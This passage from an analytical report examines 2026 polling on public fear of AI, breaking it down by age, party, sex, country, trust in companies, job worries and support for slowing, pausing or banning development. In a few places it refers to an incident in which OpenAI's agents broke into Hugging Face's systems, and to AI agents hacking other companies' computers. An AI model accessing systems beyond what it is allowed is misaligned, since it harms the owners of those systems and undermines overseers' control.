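On other questions, young adults are already the most negative. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who see more harm than good in AI rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over. Yet young adults are also the most likely to use AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and over.

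Part of the age gap arises because older people were more likely to be unsure. In the same survey, 48 percent of the youngest group and 35 percent of the oldest expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but 21 percent of the oldest were unsure, compared with 8 percent of the youngest. Among those who gave an opinion, the gap shrinks from 13 points to about 8.

Work probably explains some of the rest, because a 22-year-old has about four decades of work ahead and often hasn't yet found the job she wants. Some young adults also believe that the job losses have begun. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27 percent of people aged 18 to 34 thought that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, which is more than research suggests. But young adults don't clearly expect more job losses than other people of working age. In Pew's June survey, 73 percent of those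 under 30 expected fewer jobs, as did 72 to 74 percent of those aged 30 to 64. Young adults also aren't unusually worried about the jobs they have. Quinnipiac found that 26 percent of employed members of Generation Z (born from 1997 on) were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete, compared with 34 percent of millennials.

Using AI can also show people what they dislike about it. In a Pew survey, 20 percent of all adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 2 percent of those 65 and over. Most of the older group don't use chatbots, so it is fairer to compare only users, among whom the figures are about 31 and 9 percent. People may also use a tool because their classmates or employers do. In a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that two in three people under 35 didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway.

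In Quinnipiac's March poll, groups that used AI more at work were less likely to expect it to do more harm than good, so the poll doesn't support the conclusion that using AI turns people against it. Among white-collar workers, 49 percent used AI in their jobs and 50 percent expected more harm than good, compared with 18 and 59 percent of blue-collar workers. The differences were larger by income. Among people with household incomes above $200,000, 62 percent of those employed used AI at work and 41 percent of the whole group expected more harm. Below $50,000, the figures were 11 and 60 percent.

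Age is an exception to this pattern, possibly because young people use AI mostly outside paid work. Only 21 percent of employed Generation Z respondents told Quinnipiac that they used AI to do their job, compared with 39 percent of Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980. Pew found a figure of 41 percent for employed adults under 30, but it asked whether they ever used a chatbot for work tasks, so someone who had tried it once could say yes. If Quinnipiac's figure is closer to the truth, many young people see AI in their classes and social lives, while older and better-paid colleagues see it save them time at work.

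Several polls don't find that the young are more negative at all:

- In December 2025, according to Napolitan News Service's *Voters Split on What AI Means for America* (2025), voters aged 18 to 34 were the most optimistic age group.
- In May 2026, CBS News found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that they were more familiar with it.
- In September, CBS News wrote that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship".
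- In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55 percent of Generation Z and 58 percent of baby boomers expected more harm than good in daily life, which is no real difference.

Timing may explain the first of these. Young adults' opinions were changing quickly, and December 2025 falls halfway between Pew surveys that put their concern at 47 and 55 percent. Timing can't explain the CBS result on jobs, because Quinnipiac had found the opposite two months earlier, when 81 percent of Generation Z and 66 percent of baby boomers expected fewer jobs. The opt-in panel behind the CBS polls may have attracted young people who are unusually fond of technology. Chance also contributes. If Generation Z made up a fifth of Quinnipiac's 1,397 respondents, the margin of error for that group was about 6 points even before weighting.

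There is good evidence that young adults have become more negative about AI since 2024. Pew and Gallup both found this by repeating questions with the same wording. Young adults now tend to be more negative than everyone else when pollsters ask about society or the next 20 years, but not on every question.

### Party, sex, education and knowledge

Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but that the parties were about even in the June 2025 survey, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited. That October, Eom and colleagues also found almost no difference in how the parties rated AI's risk to society.

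In 2026 the order reversed, and Democrats became more worried than Republicans. Quinnipiac's March poll found 49 percent of Democrats very concerned about AI, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. By October, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society in the ABC poll. Also by October, AP reported that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The polls asked different questions, so nobody can date the change exactly, but it is too large and consistent to be noise.

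Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about some harms than others. In the ABC poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality. The gap was smaller for the risk of people losing the ability to decide for themselves, at 68 and 55 percent. Majorities in both parties also saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses.

Women are more negative about AI than men are. In March, 61 percent of women and 49 percent of men told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Among employed people, 39 percent of women and 23 percent of men were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete. Reuters, however, found that men and women were about equally likely to worry about job loss in their household. These results can both be true, because a husband and wife who worry about her job will both say yes to a question about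 the household.

Education seems to affect how much good people expect from AI more than how much danger they see. Eom and colleagues found that college graduates and people with a high school education or less were equally likely (48 percent) to rate the risk to society in the top two levels. But 28 percent of the graduates expected large benefits for society, compared with 21 percent of the less educated group. Quinnipiac similarly found that graduates were as likely as others to be very concerned, but less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good (51 versus 58 percent).

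Across 25 countries, women, older people, people with less education and those who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). Some of them may be no more afraid than anyone else but less excited, which matters for any question that asks people to weigh one feeling against the other.

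People who say they know more about AI tend to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to expect more good than harm (40 percent against 22 percent). YouGov's finding that frequent AI users worry more about human extinction may fit this pattern. Someone who finds a chatbot useful can also conclude that something so capable could be dangerous.

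### Other countries

In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, Americans were among the most worried about AI. Across all the countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited, a share matched only in Italy, compared with 19 percent in India and 16 percent in South Korea, the lowest of any country surveyed.

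Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately. It interviewed 23,532 people under 75 in March and April 2026 about "products and services using artificial intelligence", and these are the percentages who agreed with each statement:

| Country | AI makes me nervous | AI makes me excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 33 | 38 |
| Great Britain | 62 | 29 | 38 |
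| India | 63 | 79 | 80 |
| China | 40 | 83 | 85 |
| South Korea | 40 | 74 | 67 |
| Japan | 31 | 47 | 50 |

India is one of the least worried countries in Pew's survey and one of the most nervous in Ipsos's. These results don't have to conflict. In the Ipsos survey, 63 percent of Indian respondents said they were nervous and 79 percent said they were excited, so at least 42 percent must have said they were both. Pew would probably have recorded many of them as "equally concerned and excited". Britons are about as nervous as Indians, but most Britons are not excited.

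Chinese respondents were much less nervous and much more excited about AI than Americans. Japan had low figures for both, and only 48 percent of Japanese respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the lowest share of the 32 countries. Their low nervousness may partly reflect a lack of interest.

Across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous (52 percent) and most likely to be excited (56 percent). Elsewhere in its report, Ipsos describes younger people as "less excited", which contradicts the 56 percent figure.

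The questions explain only some of the differences between the two surveys. About half of Brazilians told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, but only 41 percent told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, well below the 32-country average. The year between the surveys might explain some of this gap, as might differences in who took part. If Ipsos recruited its Indian and Brazilian respondents online, as it did abroad for its 2025 international survey, it missed people without internet access. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet less are more often concerned, so online samples probably overstate optimism about AI in countries with limited access.

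Other distortions are harder to estimate. "Nervous" may be a stronger word in one language than in another, and people in some cultures may be more inclined to agree with survey statements, which would raise the figures for both nervousness and excitement. Respondents in China may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Some people have no opinion to report. Pew Research Center found that a median of 14 percent across its 25 countries had heard nothing at all about AI.

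Comparisons over time within one country avoid many of these problems. The share of Americans who told Ipsos that AI made them nervous has been 63 or 64 percent every year since 2023, which is consistent with Pew's flat trend. Excitement about AI fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 8 in Great Britain between 2025 and 2026. Ipsos has no such comparison for China or India because neither was among the 28 countries included in both surveys.

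Neither pollster's question is about AI escaping human control. A Briton who is nervous about "products and services" may be thinking of a chatbot that gives her mother bad medical advice. These surveys can show that the British are less enthusiastic about AI than the Chinese, but not which public is more afraid of losing control of it.

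## Where the fear comes from

Psychologists began studying why some technologies frighten people more than others decades before chatbots were widely used. The best-known answer is Paul Slovic's, which he summarized in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from handguns to nuclear power, on scales such as newness, deadliness and how much control people had over them. Most of the ratings fell into two clusters, which Slovic called "dread" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread if people feel that they can't control it, didn't choose it and could die from it in large numbers at once. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to see, slow to cause harm and poorly understood by science.

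People thought the hazards with high dread scores were the riskiest and wanted the strictest rules for them. The number of deaths a hazard caused in an ordinary year mattered much less to them.

An AI system that escaped human control would score near the top on almost all of these scales. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver interviewed by AP in October 2026, said he could do nothing to control AI. AI also scores high on unknown risk, since even its developers learn what a new model will do largely by testing it.

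Slovic's "unknown" covers more than whether someone has used a technology, so fear of AI can rise even as more people try it. Someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing when it will be wrong or what it will do to her profession. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 percent, while the share who used them for research rose from 37 to 51 percent. Over the same period, the share who expected more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points. Only 21 percent of respondents trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time.

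Slovic's account explains why people find AI frightening once they imagine it out of control, but not how they came to imagine that or why some people worry more than others.

### Films and stories

Many people who study AI blame fiction for the public's fear of it. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports that most of the experts interviewed thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction authors' imaginations rather than from the state of the technology. Some also thought these stories distracted the public from what AI can do. The interviews recorded experts' opinions and didn't measure how the stories affected the public.

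*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel in Britain about eight short statements on what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. One fearful statement, which the paper called the Uprising narrative, was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44 percent had heard this idea in the media or in conversation. On a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, 45 percent chose one of the three most concerned points and 7 percent chose one of the three most excited. More respondents had heard the idea that machines would replace people in jobs and relationships (55 percent), and slightly more were concerned about it (51 percent).

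The survey also asked people to describe AI to a friend in their own words. Of the 622 who did, a quarter mentioned robots, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Just 14 people in the survey mentioned fiction, most often Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* Films may still have influenced the others, because they usually show AI as a robot and people can pick up an image from a film without citing it. But "in the media or in conversation" also includes newspapers, so the 44 percent can't be attributed to films.

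Survey evidence counts against stories as the main reason why some people worry about AI more than others. If hearing the Uprising story makes people afraid of AI, the groups that know it best should be the most afraid. In Britain, men were more likely to know it than women (48 percent compared with 39 percent), as were people with more education and income compared with the rest (47 percent compared with 39 percent). American polls in 2026 found the reverse pattern for worry, as women and people on low incomes were more negative about AI. The comparison is rough because the surveys were done in different countries at least seven years apart, and the American questions were about harm in daily life.

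Fiction is more likely to have supplied the idea originally. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) covers a British Science Association survey in which 36 percent of the public already believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. This was more than six years before ChatGPT, and before any break-in by an AI agent. But famous scientists had already started issuing warnings. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could end the human race, so experts may have influenced even this early figure.

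None of these studies showed a film to a random half of its subjects and compared the two halves afterward, which researchers would have to do to isolate the effect of films.

### Warnings from experts

The largest jump in American concern came between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. ChatGPT was about two weeks old during the first survey, so most of its spread to the public happened between the two. The open letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction that the heads of the leading companies signed also came out in that period. The national figures therefore can't be used to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings.

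Kestin and Soares studied the audience at one such warning, a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. After the talk, the audience's average estimate of the risk was about 6 percentage points higher than before. Of the 35 people whose answer changed, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. If the changes had come only from slightly careless answers, rises and falls would have been about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

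Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, already high, also rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17 to 28 percent.

Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, only one had heard nothing about the subject before and only four were undergraduates, so the starting figures don't describe Americans, or even Harvard. A self-selected audience can still show that a warning is able to change people's views, but only if other reasons for the change are ruled out, and there was no comparison group to do that. A group that heard an equally long talk on, say, AI in medicine would have helped show how much of the change came from the warning itself. Another 40 people answered only the survey before the talk and 24 only the one after it, and anyone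 who left unimpressed is missing from the results. There was also no survey a month later to show whether the change lasted.

People new to the subject were the most likely to change their minds. They raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points among people who had heard a great deal about it, and ended with higher estimates than that group. If warnings in the news have the same effect, a sudden rise in a national poll will come mostly from people who are new to the question, and the rise may not last.

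*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) included the control group that the Harvard study lacked. In three online experiments in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to one of four groups. Three of the groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

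Reading five headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Warnings can therefore cause concern, at least for a few minutes, but a single set of headlines has a small effect. The experiments don't show whether the effects add up for people who have read such headlines for three years, or whether those people have stopped reacting.

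The main purpose of the experiments was to test a common complaint about talk of extinction, which is that it draws attention away from harms AI already does. If so, people who had read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did. This is how their ratings differed:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Study | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
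|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

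A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a result seriously when it is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of those would meet that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upward.

Six of the seven differences are positive, meaning that people who read about extinction became, if anything, slightly more worried about the immediate harms. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, just misses the threshold, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. There is little sign that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or misinformation.

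The result addresses only part of the complaint, though. Participants rated each harm separately and could give them all high scores, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave out documented harms.

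### The incidents of 2026

Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was small, but small events can still alarm people. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why some hazards that technical experts call minor cause strong public concern and have large effects on society. In their account, psychological, social and cultural processes can magnify or dampen the response to an event. The break-in was a good candidate for magnification because it looked like an early case of something much worse.

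The polls provide little evidence that fear of AI is growing. The Straits Times reported that the share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose three points from August to September. That is smaller than the margin of error for a change between two such polls. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents for a three-point rise to be distinguishable from chance. The September figure is the highest in the series, but the series only began in March.

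OpenAI published its notice on 21 July, so the break-in was already public by the August poll. The change from August to September could therefore reflect Coxon's resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown, but it can't measure the public's initial reaction to the break-in.

Quinnipiac conducted its two 2026 polls in March and September, before and after the summer. Between them, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell by 2 points. If the September sample was about as large as the March one, the margin of error for the change is nearly 5 points, so a true increase of more than 3 points is unlikely. The summer's news therefore didn't turn people against AI in general, though it may have changed their fear of runaway agents. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the September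 warnings.

Longer-running surveys are of limited help. Pew's most recent one ran in June 2026, a month too early. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published six days after OpenAI's notice, reported that the share of voters who feel worried by AI had fallen over three years to around four in ten. The foundation is a think tank that favors new technology, but its figure shows that worry wasn't rising on every measure before the summer.

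YouGov's question about the end of the human race shows a large increase in concern since 2023 only among liberals, while conservatives' answers barely changed. An event that frightened people in general should have affected both groups, so politics probably explains part of the change. Donald Trump has backed fast AI development, and people often take their view of an issue from politicians they like or dislike. Democrats were already much more concerned than Republicans in Quinnipiac's March poll, so the summer can't have created this divide.

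None of these polls surveyed the same people before and after the break-in, which would have been the best way to detect a small effect. They can rule out a large jump in general hostility to AI, but they don't show whether the incidents made existing worries more specific, for instance by turning vague unease into a fear of agents that hack computers.

### Distrust of the companies

In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 45 percent of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent said "not so much," and 3 percent said they had a lot.

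The distrust predates the incidents. In early May, the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 59 percent chose none of them or were unsure, while Google came first with 10 percent. Veleonis advises companies on public opinion, so it benefits if they think the public distrusts them. The question also allowed only one choice, so a voter who mildly trusted several companies might have answered "unsure".

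People seem to judge a company largely by what they already know it for, such as a search engine or a social network. Veleonis found that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favorably, by an average of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavorably, by 20 to 42 points. If fear of AI were the main source of distrust of AI companies, it should also have hurt Google and Microsoft, which build and sell a great deal of AI.

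Distrust of AI companies could make AI more frightening. People who think a company is careless will expect more accidents, and people who think it is greedy will expect it to keep the gains and leave others with the losses. In The Decoder's account of the March poll, only 5 percent of respondents believed that organizations representing their interests were leading AI development, and 47 percent said they were not. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. This spending is unlikely to reassure people who already suspect that nobody is consulting them.

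Cave and colleagues found the same feeling in Britain years earlier. Sixty-two percent of their respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and when asked why, people wrote answers such as "Who is going to ask me?" In Slovic's terms, AI is a hazard that people neither chose nor control.

The headline figures can't show how closely distrust and fear go together. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in AI leaders and 73 percent were concerned about human survival, but Quinnipiac's release doesn't give the overlap. At least 47 percent must have held both views. The overlap would be about 54 percent (0.74 × 0.73) if the two views were unrelated, and it could be over 70 percent if they were closely related.

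Distrust also complicates the effect of expert warnings, because many of the best-known ones come from AI companies. A listener may believe a warning from Amodei because it seems to go against his interests, or dismiss it as a way to make his product sound powerful. Coxon's warning had the advantage of coming from someone who had just left such a company.

### Expected job loss

CBS News found in September 2026 that people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it, while age and party made little difference. An obvious explanation is that the threat to jobs turns people against AI, which then makes them more pessimistic about the rest of it.

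Another explanation comes from Slovic's field. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a pattern that researchers have found for many technologies: the more useful people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is. Because useful things are often dangerous in reality, the pattern suggests that many people have one overall feeling about a technology and answer every question about it based on that feeling. If so, pessimism about jobs would be another result of disliking AI, and CBS's finding would be expected whether the pessimism or the dislike came first.

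Comparing age groups partly tests whether expected job loss drives general concern about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Generation Z was much more likely than baby boomers to expect fewer jobs, so if job loss drove concern, Generation Z should have been more concerned. According to The Decoder, 78 percent of Generation Z and 82 percent of baby boomers were concerned. Older people may have had other reasons that made up the difference, but job loss clearly isn't the only source of concern.

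Worry about jobs is probably a large part of the public's fear of AI. When the Foundation for American Innovation's pollster asked voters whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned toward economic disruption. Job loss is also easier to picture than AI escaping control. Theusch described to AP a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35, doing the kind of work he does now.

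Company leaders have made the fear harder to calm by contradicting one another. Birnbaum reports that Amodei warned of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market. Jeff Bezos of Amazon predicts a labor shortage, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls AI an easy excuse for this year's layoffs, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Meanwhile, the share of adults under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 63 percent in 2024 to 73 percent.

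### The public and the experts

People who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the public. The Pew Research Center compared the two groups in a 2025 report, based on surveys from the second half of 2024. It surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Pew found that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. It also found that 39 percent of the experts and 64 percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

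Experts know far more than the public about how AI systems work, but that may not be why they are less afraid. People who enjoy AI and expect it to turn out well are more likely to make a career of it, and many experts earn their living from it. Kestin and Soares make a similar point about AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk. They add that technical knowledge could also push estimates upward, since someone who understands a problem may see better how hard it is. Also, a person who designs neural networks has no special knowledge of how employers will respond to them.

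Not all of the public's misunderstandings about AI increase fear. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, four in ten Americans thought that generative AI could only do what people told it to do, and correcting that belief would give them another reason to worry.

Slovic's research found a similar gap over nuclear power. Two of his groups of laypeople ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed each hazard's yearly deaths, and they were right by that measure. The laypeople also considered how bad an accident could be, which a yearly death count largely leaves out. Human extinction has no death count, so AI experts lack the data that gave experts on ordinary hazards their advantage. The gap between AI experts' median estimate of 5 percent and their mean of 16.2 percent shows that they also disagree widely with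 one another.

Part of the gap may come from different expectations about AI's benefits. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and a layperson who is "very concerned" about it could agree on the odds. But the researcher may expect large benefits that make the risk worth taking, while the layperson may expect to see few of them.

The two groups' predictions about jobs conflict, and employment figures will eventually show which was closer. Pew interviewed both groups before the events of 2026, and the public has since become more pessimistic about jobs.

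## From worry to support for slowing, pausing or banning AI

Some people who fear AI want safety rules, while others want slower development, a pause or a permanent ban on certain systems. News reports often treat these demands as the same, although a company could meet strict safety rules without pausing development.

These September 2026 polls come closest to measuring each demand (figures in percent):

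| Demand | What respondents were for or against | For | Against | For, among those with an opinion | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slow development | 86 | 9 | 91 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Slowdown | Slower AI development, as a good or a bad thing | 55 | 13 | 81 | Reuters/Ipsos, from The Straits Times |
| Pause | A pause in developing more advanced models, or continued development | 48 | 31 | 61 | Politico, from TheBlaze and Common Dreams |
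| Pause and permanent ban | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68 | 25 | 73 | Data for Progress, from Common Dreams |

A pause is much less popular than a slowdown. The raw figures, 48 percent support for a pause and 55 percent for a slowdown, understate the gap because about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer. Among people with an opinion, support for a pause is 20 points lower, and outright opposition is more than twice as high.

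The last row breaks the pattern because the combined pause and ban got more support than the pause alone, even though anyone who wants both should also want the pause. The combination probably did better because Data for Progress asked likely voters about a single proposal, while Politico asked all adults to choose between pausing and continuing.

Quinnipiac University Poll also had respondents choose among four options for what American AI companies should do, which shows which demand people prefer in a way that separate polls can't. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47 percent, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The other 23 percent chose one of the two remaining options or gave no answer.

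Quinnipiac's "stop" is a pause, because it would end once somebody could evaluate the systems. It drew 18 points less support than Politico's pause, and much of the difference is probably because Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down. In Politico's poll, a person who wants AI companies to slow down a little has to choose between pausing and continuing, and may well choose the pause. At least 56 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent standards without choosing a stop, so support for rules on AI doesn't necessarily mean support for halting it.

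CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 30 percent, because someone can want a temporary halt to the most powerful systems and still want to keep using a chatbot.

Pollsters also ask whether AI is developing too fast, which measures discontent with the pace rather than demand for action. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September said it was, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. This view was already common before the Hugging Face break-in. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports a figure of 71 percent from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The two pollsters use different panels, so the lower September figure doesn't show a decline, but it gives no sign that the summer's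 events created the wish for a slower pace.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about pace than about control. Labow reports that Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. In Politico's poll, 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 44 percent of Donald Trump's wanted a pause. But when the AI Policy Institute polled likely voters in June, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Republicans who want a slower pace have to disagree with Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, but requiring an off switch needn't slow development.

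### When the question names a cost

People often support a policy until they hear its drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned one, "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent still said yes. But this is a weak test of that support, because most people with an opinion in the Reuters/Ipsos poll considered slower development a good thing rather than a drawback.

Falling behind another country is a more serious drawback of slowing AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Naming China doesn't seem to change this much. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten favored rapid advances to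 stay ahead of countries like China.

Yet CBS News found that most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. If at least half the public holds that view and 73 percent put safety first, at least 23 percent must hold both. The true overlap is probably larger, and there are several sensible ways to hold both views:

- A voter thinks American companies are a year ahead of Chinese ones and would spend six months of that lead on safety tests.
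- Another wants the two governments to agree on a slower pace, but wants to stay ahead until they do.
- A third cares about both goals and picks safety only because the pollster makes her choose.
- A fourth thinks that a country whose AI systems keep breaking into other companies' computers will lose the race anyway.

These voters would give both pollsters the same answers but disagree about what to do if China refused to slow down. Neither trade-off question measures that disagreement, since someone can put safety first without believing that the United States will lose its lead as a result. Pollsters could ask the harder question of whether people would accept a slowdown that let China build the most capable systems first.

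Some people would probably accept even that. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told AP that she didn't understand why Americans had to do something just because China was doing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that, when people rated the government's goals one at a time, slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did.

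CBS may have found more enthusiasm for beating China because respondents could agree that the country must do so without giving anything up. AP-NORC let people call the goal "somewhat" important, and some who told CBS that the country must develop AI faster might have chosen that answer.

### Polls published for a cause

The figure of 68 percent support for the Sanders–Casar proposal comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the pause and the ban together. According to Common Dreams, 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent of Republicans were in favor.

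How much weight such a poll deserves depends on who paid for it, how the question described the proposal, and whether respondents heard the case against it. Common Dreams didn't publish the full question or name any client, and it mentioned no opposing arguments. Its readers can't tell whether support would stay at 68 percent if the question also mentioned China, lost medical research or the difficulty of defining superintelligence.

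The 63 percent support among Republicans suggests that the question didn't name Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known politicians on the left. Respondents may have judged the policy without knowing it was his. That would make the result a fair measure of their views on the policy, but a poor predictor of their views on the bill once the parties start arguing about it.

Combining the two measures also makes it unclear what people supported. Someone who wants a pause but considers superintelligence a fantasy can say yes, as can someone who cares only about the ban. One strength of the poll is that most of the interviews probably took place before Jacob Coxon's warning spread, since Data for Progress published the results the day after he resigned from Anthropic.

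Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence alone. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Unlike Sanders and Casar's definition, this one includes a system that its owners could always switch off. Even so, 61 percent of the voters expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI.

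Bryson Gillette released the survey under its own name at the end of October, a few days before the midterm elections. As far as Mousicos's article shows, the firm isn't campaigning for a ban, but it sells communications advice, and a poll showing that companies lack public trust is good advertising for that service. The survey question also measured disapproval of companies building superintelligence, not support for a law against it. A voter can disapprove and still doubt that Congress could forbid it, or prefer that a government laboratory build it.

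In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 82 percent of respondents agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI "until they can show it can be controlled". That condition probably explains much of the 24-point difference from Bryson Gillette's poll. People who look forward to superintelligence can agree that its makers should first show they can control it, so the 82 percent includes people who would oppose a permanent ban. The institute also used agree/disagree statements, which tend to inflate agreement.

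Such a condition can make a demand sound milder than it is, because the moratorium lasts forever if nobody finds a way to show that the system is controllable. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If all respondents answered both questions, at least a third supported both stopping development and continuing it slowly. Many of them may simply have approved of whatever sounded cautious.

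Pollsters can present both sides instead. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) described the benefits of AI to its respondents before the concerns, some of which it called "long term or hypothetical". It then explained the danger of bad actors using AI against energy grids or weapons systems, as well as some experts' worries about highly intelligent systems. Answers given after such an introduction show what people think once they have heard something from each side, which may differ from what the public ordinarily thinks. These answers are more useful for guessing how support would hold up in a campaign, where people would also hear from opponents of a ban.

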